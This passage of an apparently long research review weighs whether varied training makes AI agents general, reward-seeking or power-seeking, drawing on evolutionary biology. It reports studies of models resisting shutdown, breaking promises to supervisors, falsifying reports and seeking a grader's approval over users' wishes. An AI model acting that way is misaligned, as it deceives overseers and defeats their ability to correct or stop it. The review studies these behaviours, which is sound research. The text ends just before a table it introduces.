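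Ferretti and colleagues compare this with mini-batching, in which an AI system learns from small random samples of its training data. If each sample comes from one setting, differences between samples may favour solutions that work in all of them. Mixing the settings within each sample would hide those differences. They tested the idea on simulated populations rather than on AI agents, so we don't yet know whether it explains the breadth of trained policies.

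### When tasks interfere

Training one agent on many tasks can also make it worse at each. *SEAgent* (2025) describes an agent that learns to use computer programs by practising on them. A single agent trained on all the programs at once did worse than separate agents trained on one program each. The researchers then trained a new model to imitate successful runs from all the specialists, and gave it more reinforcement learning across every program. This model did better than both the first generalist and the specialists combined. The tasks were therefore compatible, and the first generalist did worse because of how it learned. Biologists face a similar problem when they try to distinguish a true trade-off from slow adaptation.

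Specialists often learn faster as well. In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), robot controllers evolved to do either a whole foraging job or one part of it. The generalists took 30 generations to score reliably above zero, while the specialists improved steadily during that time. This fits the argument that specialists persist because they adapt faster, but each specialist also had an easier job to learn.

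Competition between agents can favour specialists too. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) followed identical learners competing in an environment that switched between four market conditions, such as rising and falling prices. A few lucky early wins led each learner to concentrate on one condition, and after 500 rounds each condition had its own specialist, much as in Levene's model of the wood and the meadow. In a simulated economy of language-model agents, *Economy of Minds* (2026) found that a generalist's instructions grew longer and more cautious with each revision, because its mistakes came from so many kinds of task. Specialists won control of the market because they kept making the same kind of mistake, which a precise rule could correct.

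Developers also train agents on one task after another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve trained with one target, and the other 96 with a first target and then a second. The researchers then placed each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

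The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents that had trained on two targets still favoured features of the first, even when the second did not share them. If both targets had the same shape or colour, that shared feature became more important and the agent learned less about the second target's new feature. Changing the order of the two targets could therefore produce an agent with different preferences.

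Agents trained on a wider range of features also pursued a wider range of objects. This is breadth in the goals an agent pursues, not in how many tasks it can do well. An agent that can find its way through any maze may still head for the wrong object. The tasks were much simpler than those used to train language models, so these effects may differ in strength there.

### Choosing between strategies

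A broad agent may need several strategies and a way to choose between them. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied this with a small language model and two kinds of arithmetic problem. In evaluation problems, the model receives a number and a list of operations and must find the result. In inversion problems, it receives the result and must find the starting number. The model can work forward through the operations, which suits evaluation, or backward, which suits inversion.

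The researchers first trained models to imitate worked examples that used only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning, or a random mixture of both. They then trained the models on longer problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems.

| Reasoning in the examples | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
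| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Models that had seen only one strategy became good at the problems it suited but made almost no progress on the others. Models that had seen both strategies chose between them at random at first, but within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning they learned to match the strategy to the problem. They then learned to carry out each strategy more accurately, provided that the training problems were harder than the original examples.

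The change resembles a shift from diversified hedging to plasticity, though Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not use biological terms. At first the model mixed strategies regardless of the problem, and later it used the type of problem as a cue. The rarer strategy survived even when it was seldom useful. In one version, 90 per cent of the training problems were evaluation problems, so the model used forward reasoning about 90 per cent of the time, yet its overall accuracy was still nearly perfect. Earlier studies found that reinforcement learning tends to converge on a single strategy, which may be the natural outcome when one strategy is best for every problem.

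Reinforcement learning did not produce a new strategy in any of these experiments. Models that had never seen two problems chained together did not learn to solve such chains, even though they could solve the separate parts. But the runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and used one small model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite another experiment in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had, and work suggesting that new abilities can appear with longer training on hard problems.

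## Does training select strategies as natural selection does?

In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, reinforcement learning taught a model to use each strategy on the problems it suited. An equation from evolutionary biology exactly describes both this change and the spread of useful traits under natural selection. But the equation holds for any process that makes some things more common and others rarer, so it can't show that training favours the same strategies as natural selection. Whether training does so depends on how it averages success across settings and whether it preserves strategies that aren't currently in use.

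### The Price equation

George Price published the equation in 1970. Let z be an individual's trait, such as a plant's height, and let w be its relative fitness, here its number of offspring divided by the population's average. The average of w is therefore 1. Let Δz be the difference between the average height of a plant's offspring and the plant's own height. Each parent counts in the next generation in proportion to its offspring, so the new average height is E[w(z + Δz)], where E is the average over all parents. Subtracting the old average, E[z], gives

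change in average = E[wz] − E[z] + E[wΔz]

Since E[w] is 1, the first two terms equal E[wz] − E[w]E[z], which is the covariance of w and z. So

change in average = Cov(w, z) + E[wΔz]

The first term is selection, which is positive if taller plants leave more offspring. The second is transmission, the part of the change that comes from offspring differing from their parents.

Suppose three plants are 10, 20 and 30 cm tall and leave 0, 1 and 2 offspring, each 2 cm shorter than its parent. The offspring are 18, 28 and 28 cm tall, so the average rises from 20 to about 24.7 cm. Selection adds about 6.7 cm to the average and transmission subtracts 2 cm.

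The equation holds whatever the reason tall plants leave more offspring. They may have grown in better soil, for example. Their offspring, scattered over all kinds of soil, may then be no taller than the previous generation, in which case the transmission term cancels the selection term.

### Traits that hitchhike

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for the training of language models. The population consists of every possible pair of a prompt and a response, weighted by its probability. The ratio of a response's probability after a training update to its probability before takes the place of relative fitness, and it also averages 1, because probabilities add up to 1. If a trait depends only on the text, as flattery does, a response has the same score whichever version of the model wrote it, so the transmission term is zero.

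Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the spread or decline of a trait that the reward does not explicitly target. They compare it to an experiment that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959, in which he bred silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

To test the idea, Soubki and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters (adjustable weights) on multiple-choice arithmetic. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Some runs had no hints. In the others, each prompt included a hint, such as a statement that another person had suggested answer D, and the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update. The researchers then gave the models 512 questions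 with wrong hints, and changed the hint to see whether the answer changed with it.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. In the other runs, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training.

The hint is a cue, and following it improves a model's accuracy whenever the hint is right more often than the model's own arithmetic. With four options, a hint that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a guess, while one that is right half the time is twice as good. The models did badly in the test because the hints there were always wrong. Langerhans and DeWitt's snails made a similar mistake when they grew defences against harmless sunfish.

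Following hints may not have been the best strategy even during training. Following hints that are right half the time earns half the possible reward, while doing the sums correctly earns all of it. If this small model could have learned the sums, training stopped at a strategy that was easier to learn, as it did for a while in Ku and colleagues' transformers.

Hint-following also differs from the foxes' floppy ears because it earned reward itself. Soubki and colleagues' definition covers both cases because it depends only on whether the reward explicitly targets the trait. In a second experiment, which is closer to the fox case, the researchers tracked 15 internal features of a larger model as it trained on word problems. Features that were initially more active in correct answers generally became more active, and those initially more active in wrong answers generally became less active.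 Most of this change happened in the first five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

In both experiments, the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. In the hint experiment, they differed by less than 0.033 on average at the end of training. This match confirms that the sampling works, but it does not test a theory, because the equation must hold and the researchers calculated the covariance from the actual changes in probability. They describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. They also froze the layers where they measured the internal features, which made transmission zero. In ordinary training those layers change too, so the same response may produce different internal activity after an update.

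### Why variety may favour general strategies

Forecasting which traits will spread requires a theory of why they go together with reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model aims for whatever the grader (the process that scores its work) will score highly.

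Training in varied environments could favour general strategies over tricks that work in only one. Suppose developers run 10,000 training episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. If all of them take place in one environment, the agent can practise a local trick in all 10,000. If the developers divide them equally among 100 environments, it can practise each local trick in only 100. It can practise a general strategy in every environment. If an episode elsewhere counts half as much as one in the same environment, the general strategy gets the equivalent of 100 + 0.5 × 9,900 = 5,050 episodes of practice for each environment. That is about half of what it would get if all the training took place in one environment, whereas each local trick gets 1 per cent as much.

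In Whitlock's argument about parasites, a mutation loses part of its advantage in a generalist for the same reason, but only if it helps on just one of the two hosts.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, makes a similar prediction about reward-seeking. In the model, a trained agent attempts each task either by reasoning about reward or by using a skill specific to that task. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reasoning about reward wins if it starts out more successful and the task-specific skill does not catch up too quickly. Reasoning about reward can also win from an equal start if it improves much faster.

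When an agent trains in many environments, practice in one also helps in others. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do, it becomes more likely to win as the number of environments grows. It can win even if it is very rare at first, but the rarer it is, the more environments this takes. On a log-log plot of initial frequency against number of environments, the boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line.

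The result depends heavily on those two conditions. If explicit reasoning about reward took effort and added nothing to a model's score, varied training would not favour it. *Physics of RL* also assumes that getting better at a task by one approach does not improve the other approach, which its author calls probably unrealistic. One commenter complained that the model leaves out the effort of learning a skill, and pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well without being reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore favour habits such as checking one's work or reading instructions carefully, rather than reward-seeking. The argument gives a reason to expect general strategies, but which of them spreads depends on how much each one raises the score and how common it is at the start.

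### Does training make models seek reward?

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. A well-known program for a boat-racing game learned to earn a high score by spinning in circles. It was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. A model is reward-seeking without reward-hacking if it considers faking its test results but does the work honestly because it expects the grader to notice.

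As that example suggests, a reward-seeking model can behave as its developers want for as long as the grader rewards that behaviour. To distinguish such a model from one that aims to do what its developers want, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one way of writing code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The more the copies' code differed in the direction of their graders' preferences, the more reward-seeking the model. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise the test.

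They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied. When neither competing preference was the grader's, the difference changed comparatively little between versions. This makes it less likely that later versions had just become better at absorbing documents.

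In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

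The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any documents. The main change was that the model became honest when it believed the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

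The method also gave sensible results for models whose aims the researchers knew. They trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and each sided most with the party it had learned to please. A model that other researchers had trained to reward-hack had a difference of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original model.

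*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase. Both results may be right, because Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3. The replication was one person's course project, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce reward-seeking.

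Neither study tests whether the variety of training environments affects reward-seeking. The o3 comparison is between earlier and later points in a single training run, so the increase could come from the amount of training, the particular tasks or the model's growing knowledge of how developers train it. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on few environments and others on many, then measure reward-seeking in each.

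### What training averages

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over episodes. If one policy earns 10 in half of its settings and 0 in the other half, and another earns 4 in all of them, the averages are 5 and 4, so training favours the first. A lineage with the first policy's results would die out in its first bad year, because offspring multiply from one generation to the next. The policy can continue after an episode with no reward, because rewards are added across episodes and each episode starts afresh.

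Training therefore resembles individual-level variation, where the arithmetic mean applies and a mixture of strategies never beats its best component. Suppose the right answer to a question is A 60 per cent of the time and B otherwise, and nothing in the question indicates which. A model that always answers A is right 60 per cent of the time. A model that randomly answers A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent is right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so training on average reward favours always answering A.

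Language models are first trained differently, to predict text. This training maximises the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. Kelly's gambler follows the same rule, so the best prediction gives A a probability of 60 per cent and B 40 per cent. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves more generally that if a model does not distinguish between several states of the world, its best prediction is the average of what each state would produce, weighted by how common each state is. A language model therefore learns to hedge at this stage, and reinforcement learning then removes the reason for hedging.

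Many developers use a method called GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The usual version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, this amounts to maximising the average of 2 arcsin(√p) across prompts, where p is the chance of success on a prompt. An improvement from 1 to 2 per cent then counts about four times as much as one from 50 to 51 per cent, so hard prompts get more weight than in a plain average. But in the example with A and B, if all the responses in a group face the same hidden answer, the best policy is still to always answer A rather than hedge.

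Developers can reward long-run growth, but the reward has to include the logarithm of final wealth or something like it. Growth that multiplies within an episode is not enough to produce caution. Suppose a program starts with one unit of money and bets ten times, with a 60 per cent chance each time of doubling its stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. If it always bets everything, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of ending with 1,024 units and otherwise ends with nothing, for an average of 6.2. If it bets a fifth of its money each time, the average is only 1.5, but it can never go bankrupt. A program that maximises its average final wealth should bet everything, while one that maximises the average logarithm of its final wealth should bet a fifth.

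In practice, limited training may produce some caution by accident. The program that bets everything has a better than even chance of never winning in 100 training episodes, so it may learn to avoid betting everything even though that strategy has the highest average reward. In Ferretti and colleagues' model, variable fitness is similarly a disadvantage in small populations.

Hedging also matters less when an agent can tell which setting it is in. In the first example, a policy that recognised each setting and earned 10 in both would beat the other two. An organism may need sense organs and time to grow before it can use a cue, whereas a language model receives its prompt before it answers and processes it whether or not it is useful. Misreading one prompt also need not affect the next, so errors average out. None of these papers draws the comparison, but the biology suggests that training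 should favour plastic policies over fixed generalists when observations reveal the setting. Ku and colleagues' transformers mostly fit this expectation.

A policy may still ignore differences that did not matter in training. Dalla Riva shows that a model can reach the lowest possible prediction error while treating two situations as the same, if no training text distinguishes them. If the situations later require different responses, the model will make mistakes that could not have shown up in training.

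### One network in place of many lineages

In nature, genotypes compete as separate lineages. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of 100 types that grow independently of one another. After any number of generations, however the environment has changed, the population is at least a hundredth of the size it would have reached if all its founders had belonged to the most successful type, because one in a hundred of them did.

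McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, study selection as a process by which populations learn about their environment. They measure its inefficiency with regret, a quantity from computer science that here compares a lineage's fitness with what it could have achieved if it had already had the information. They find that selection is an optimal long-run method for the basic problem that evolving populations face, and that in complex environments it gains information more efficiently than comparable processes.

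This does not carry over directly to a trained network, because its strategies share the same weights. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a formula for the interaction. When training reinforces response j, the logarithm of the probability of response i changes by approximately

η × Aⱼ × (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

where η is the size of the training steps, Aⱼ measures how well response j scored, and Uᵢ and Uⱼ are the directions in which the weights would have to move to make each response more likely. If the directions are similar, reinforcing one response reinforces the other. If they are opposed, it suppresses the other. By contrast, when one plant in a population leaves many seeds, the genes of its neighbours stay the same.

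Rare strategies can also spread more slowly in training than in nature. Suppose a strategy has a share p of a model's responses and earns Δ more reward than the only alternative. In the standard model of natural selection, its share grows at a rate of

p(1 − p)Δ

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, where the model stores one adjustable number for each strategy, the rate is instead

2p²(1 − p)²Δ

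When a strategy has a 50 per cent share, a simple training method increases that share half as fast as natural selection does. At 1 per cent, the rate is about a fiftieth. Training can reinforce a strategy only after it appears in a sample, and adjusting the number that sets a strategy's probability has less effect when the strategy is rare. Methods for large models change these rates, but *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, also describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, which makes the model's starting point important. In nature, by contrast, competition often gives rare types an advantage.

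Selection among whole models would resemble evolution more closely. Dalla Riva applies evolutionary theory to language models only under explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection among lineages of models. A single training run does not meet these conditions, but developers roughly meet them when they train several variants, keep the best and build the next generation from it.

### When training narrows

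Huang and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding problems continued for a long time, accuracy often rose at first and then fell abruptly. They saw this in two families of models and with five versions of the training method.

Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a group of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. In a check on maths problems, solutions that used the same recognisable method were much more strongly linked in this way than solutions that used different methods. The paper proves that, under assumptions that fit typical training, GRPO and two related methods are very likely to concentrate almost all of a model's responses to a given problem on one strategy. It also proves that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to keep its accuracy over many problems, and that this minimum is higher for higher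 accuracy. Huang and colleagues argue that accuracy collapses when concentration pushes the model below this minimum.

The second result is less intuitive, since a model that kept one correct method for each problem could still solve them all. The result also assumes that different problems rarely share an answer. Huang and colleagues note that this assumption fails for GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, where a model may narrow without collapsing.

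In their remedy, another model writes short descriptions of four possible methods for each training problem, and the trained model practises all of them. A penalty then slows the fastest-growing strategies and helps those that lag behind. The table shows accuracy for a model with four billion parameters. AIME26 is a set of competition problems, and MATH-500 is a broader set of maths problems.

| Training | AIME26 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
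|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 81.6% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with the four methods | 43.3% | 81.6% | 37.8% |
| GRPO with the four methods and the penalty | 56.7% | 86.8% | 47.9% |

Describing several methods did not help on its own, so the gains depended on keeping them all in use. The advantage over other standard training methods was smaller on MATH-500 and GPQA, at 2.5 and 2.1 points. The theory does not predict a collapse on GPQA, so the improvement there suggests that preserving several strategies can help for reasons other than preventing collapse.

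The penalty works like the competition in Levene's wood and meadow, where each type grows more slowly as it becomes more common. Ordinary training on average reward has no such penalty. If two methods solve the same problem and one is slightly more reliable, average reward is highest when the model always uses that one, even if the other would be useful on later problems.

This also explains how both strategies in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment could survive. Each suited a type of problem that the model could recognise, so both kept earning reward. Huang and colleagues' strategies, by contrast, were alternative solutions to the same problem. Varied training can therefore preserve several strategies if each is the best response to some recognisable setting, but it does little to preserve a strategy that is second best everywhere.

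## Does breadth bring a tendency to keep options open or gain power?

A broad agent trained in many settings could still take irreversible steps without delay, shut down when asked and gather only what its task requires. Some theorems give reasons to expect agents to keep their options open, but those reasons concern an agent's goals and the layout of its environment rather than its breadth.

### Three meanings of "generalist"

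Calling an agent a generalist may mean that it can do many things, that it delays commitment, or that it controls resources with many possible uses. In the organisms described earlier, these traits often occur separately. A fixed generalist is broad but committed for life, and it need not hold any reserves. Each of a diversified hedger's offspring is also committed. A dormant desert seed is uncommitted but narrow, since the plant it grows into will need a good year. Bark beetles gain a food supply by attacking trees in groups, but this does not let them live on anything else.

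An AI agent with a broad repertoire would complete a wide range of tasks. An agent reluctant to commit would give something up to delay an irreversible step, and one seeking control would acquire more than its task requires. Theorists often use "power" for both keeping options open and gaining control, which makes the two easy to confuse.

### Why most goals favour open options

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known result about option-preserving behaviour in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They model an agent that moves among a finite number of states and earns a reward in each. Because we may not know what a future agent will be rewarded for, they consider every way of distributing a given set of rewards among the states and ask which move is best under most of them.

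Suppose an agent has two possible first moves:

- shut down, which leaves it in outcome A for good
- enter a room, where it can settle permanently in outcome B or outcome C

The agent maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the outcome it ends up in matters. The table shows the six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the outcomes.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best first move |
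|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |

Entering the room is best in four of the six cases. The same holds for any three different rewards, because shutting down is best only when A has the highest reward. If the room had nine outcomes instead of two, entering it would be best in 90 per cent of cases.

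The general proof relies on swapping rewards. Whenever shutting down is best, swapping A's reward with B's makes entering the room best. Turner and colleagues show that such a swap works whenever one branch contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the other, so at least as many reward assignments favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

They define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible goals. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. The room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. Power in this sense is access to outcomes and need not involve money or influence over people.

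The theorem covers harmless caution as well as resistance to shutdown. In Pac-Man, most possible reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's own score. A robot in a room with a vase should usually avoid breaking it straight away, because that would rule out every future with an intact vase. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

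The theorem assumes that the environment has fixed rules, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it already has the best possible policy for its reward. Avoiding shutdown also depends on the agent valuing later rewards, because an agent that cares only about its next reward compares A with the entrance to the room and has no general reason to prefer either. The proof relies on a match between branches, which irregular randomness can break. The theorem also gives equal weight to every assignment of rewards, whereas developers try to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour.

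Even under these assumptions, gaining power is not always the best move. Suppose three towns are equally likely to be an agent's best destination. A northern junction has roads to all three, while another junction leads to only two of them but by a shorter route. Going north is right only when the third town is the best destination, which is a third of the time. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves the point with an example that has the same odds.

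### From optimal agents to trained ones

Trained agents are rarely optimal, and they may not pursue their training reward at all. But Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a similar tendency arises without optimality, in any decision procedure that is easy enough to redirect. A procedure meets this condition if, for each goal that leads it into the smaller branch, several rearrangements of that goal would lead it into the larger one.

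Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider agents whose goals differ from the training reward. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted everything that happened in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar use the term "training-compatible goal set" for all the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training.

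They then imagine the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or reach n states to which it can keep returning. The agent met none of these states in training, so training puts no limit on how much it values them. For every goal that favours shutting down, there are n others that favour continuing, each made by swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of those states. So if all compatible goals are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of about n/(n + 1) or more. With four such states, the probability is about 80 per cent or more.

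This result holds only if the agent is patient, rewards are never negative, and the agent cannot get back to any familiar state from its current situation. The agent also receives the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the reward for a recurring state repeatedly, so the set-up itself favours continuing.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all goals compatible with an agent's training are equally likely. He argues that training teaches general concepts such as theft, which agents apply to new cases. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is therefore unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

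If he is right, varied training should weaken Krakovna and Kramar's argument, because an agent with wider experience meets fewer situations that are entirely new. Thorstad (2026) similarly claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that exposure to a broader range of environments makes agents less likely to learn goals that go wrong in new ones. But much depends on what the training includes, because an agent trained in a thousand mazes without a shutdown request has had no practice in responding to one. Also, in Brown and Young's mazes, agents trained on a wider range of features pursued a wider range of objects.

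### How strong is the tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. In one of his examples, each day the agent can either take the prize on offer, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes, it takes the first only if it prefers that prize to the other nine, so it waits on the first day in 90 per cent of cases. Gallow therefore agrees that such agents are biased towards choices that allow more choices later.

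Gallow denies that a bias towards later choices amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Only one plan takes the safe option at the start, while many begin with roulette and stop at different points. An agent biased towards later choices is therefore more likely to play. Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, which may work against seeking power. In a reply to commenters, he says that there are more plans that gain power early, but their results are harder to predict. He does not know which bias would be stronger.

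Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that leaves it able to do everything it could do after the alternative, and more. If the option improves its prospects in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, even at some risk. Tarsney argues that survival usually fits this description, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed.

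Gallow and Tarsney disagree less about survival than they seem to. Gallow's safe option keeps the agent alive but ends the game, leaving it with no further choices, while Tarsney is considering an agent that can still act. Tarsney also concedes that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Often we can't tell which of two such choices gives an agent more power without knowing its goals, so the theory makes no prediction about them. He expects it to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining almost total power.

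Thorstad doubts that we can predict much by counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that going there is best for most goals, so the danger would be easy to remove. A sophisticated agent might instead treat all these states as much the same, but then we can infer little about whether an agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

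Thorstad also points out that agents can have several goals. Money would help most people get what they want, but few would rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law. Keeping options open can likewise be useful to an agent without outweighing everything else it values. This does not refute the theorems, since avoiding harm to others can be part of the reward.

Another objection is that humans seek power because evolution often rewarded it directly, and that AI systems will not share this history. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith replies that the argument rests on power being useful for many goals, which could be true of agents with any history, whether or not they resemble humans. He takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that developers can actively train agents not to seek power, whereas evolution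 never actively selected against power-seeking in humans.

### What changing conditions add

None of these papers calculates the value of keeping options open when the environment changes. Simple arithmetic and the biological models suggest that such change can raise or lower that value.

Suppose an agent can commit now to a project worth 10, or wait at a cost of 1 and keep open a second project worth 6. If nothing changes, committing earns 10 and waiting earns at most 9. Now suppose the first project has a 30 per cent chance of becoming worthless, and an agent that waits will find out in time to switch. Committing is then worth 7 on average, and waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 7.8. But committing is better again if an agent that waits also has more than about a 9 per cent chance of losing both projects during the delay.

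Expiring options also weaken the tendency in the earlier decision tree. Suppose the three rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and that B and C may each vanish before the agent can settle there. If the agent enters the room and both are gone, it gets nothing. The table shows how often entering the room is still the better first move.

| Chance that each outcome in the room vanishes | Share of goals for which entering is best |
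|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 37% | 50% |
| 50% | 42% |

Changing environments can also reward quick commitment. In a dry year, a tadpole that waits too long to leave its pond dies. Lange and Sprekeler's agents did not explore when their lifetimes were too short for learning to help. Training with tight time limits might therefore teach an agent to act early, even if its tasks vary widely.

It also matters whether conditions vary between training episodes or within them. An agent has a reason to wait if it starts out uncertain and can learn more before it has to act, which is also the condition under which delaying commitment benefits organisms. Variety between episodes gives it no such reason if it can tell immediately which setting it is in and the setting then stays the same.

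There is still another way varied training could lead agents to keep their options open. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* predicts that it favours strategies that work across many environments, and avoiding irreversible steps could be one of them. But so could finishing quickly, which could lead an agent to commit early, or following instructions, which could lead it to shut down when asked.

### What tests of trained agents show

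No published experiment appears to have varied the range of training environments and measured whether agents gather more resources, avoid irreversible acts or resist shutdown as a result. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that researchers have proved or measured power-seeking only in idealised models and small grid worlds. It leaves open whether leading models represent shutdown as undesirable.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) varies the breadth of training, but it measures problem-solving. A model trained only on tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark built around everyday apps, solved 44.2 per cent of such tasks at the first attempt, compared with 34.5 per cent for a model with broader training. With ten attempts, the broader model did slightly better, at 69.0 per cent against 65.8. Broader training seems to have widened the range of solutions that the model tried. This is evidence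 about its repertoire, but not about whether it tends to keep options open or gain power.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, examined the amount of reinforcement learning rather than its variety. They gave 76 scenarios to 16 versions of the open model Olmo 3, saved at different stages of training. The scenarios concerned behaviour such as a model evading shutdown, running copies of itself and deceiving people. Another AI model judged whether each answer showed reasoning of this kind.

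| Stage of training | Answers showing such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from worked examples | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate was therefore highest early in reinforcement learning and ended below its starting level. Statistical tests support the overall decline, but the height of the peak is uncertain because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at step 200. The researchers also cut off each answer at a fixed length, so if later versions reasoned for longer, unfinished answers could account for some of the decline. The test measures what a model writes about a scenario, which may differ from what the model would do.

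Shutdown tests measure actions more directly. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models, partway through a series of maths problems, that they were about to be shut down. Three managed to continue in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent or less in two of the three, but only to 72 per cent in the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested.

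A model may also ignore a shutdown request because the request looks fake. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave seven models a way to check whether a request came from their operator. They inserted six kinds of request at ten points in recorded sessions of programming and command-line work, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of tests, depending on the source of the tasks.

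The next table shows the results for command-line tasks. The last column covers tests in which the researchers hid a false shutdown request in a file or query result, so stopping was the wrong response.

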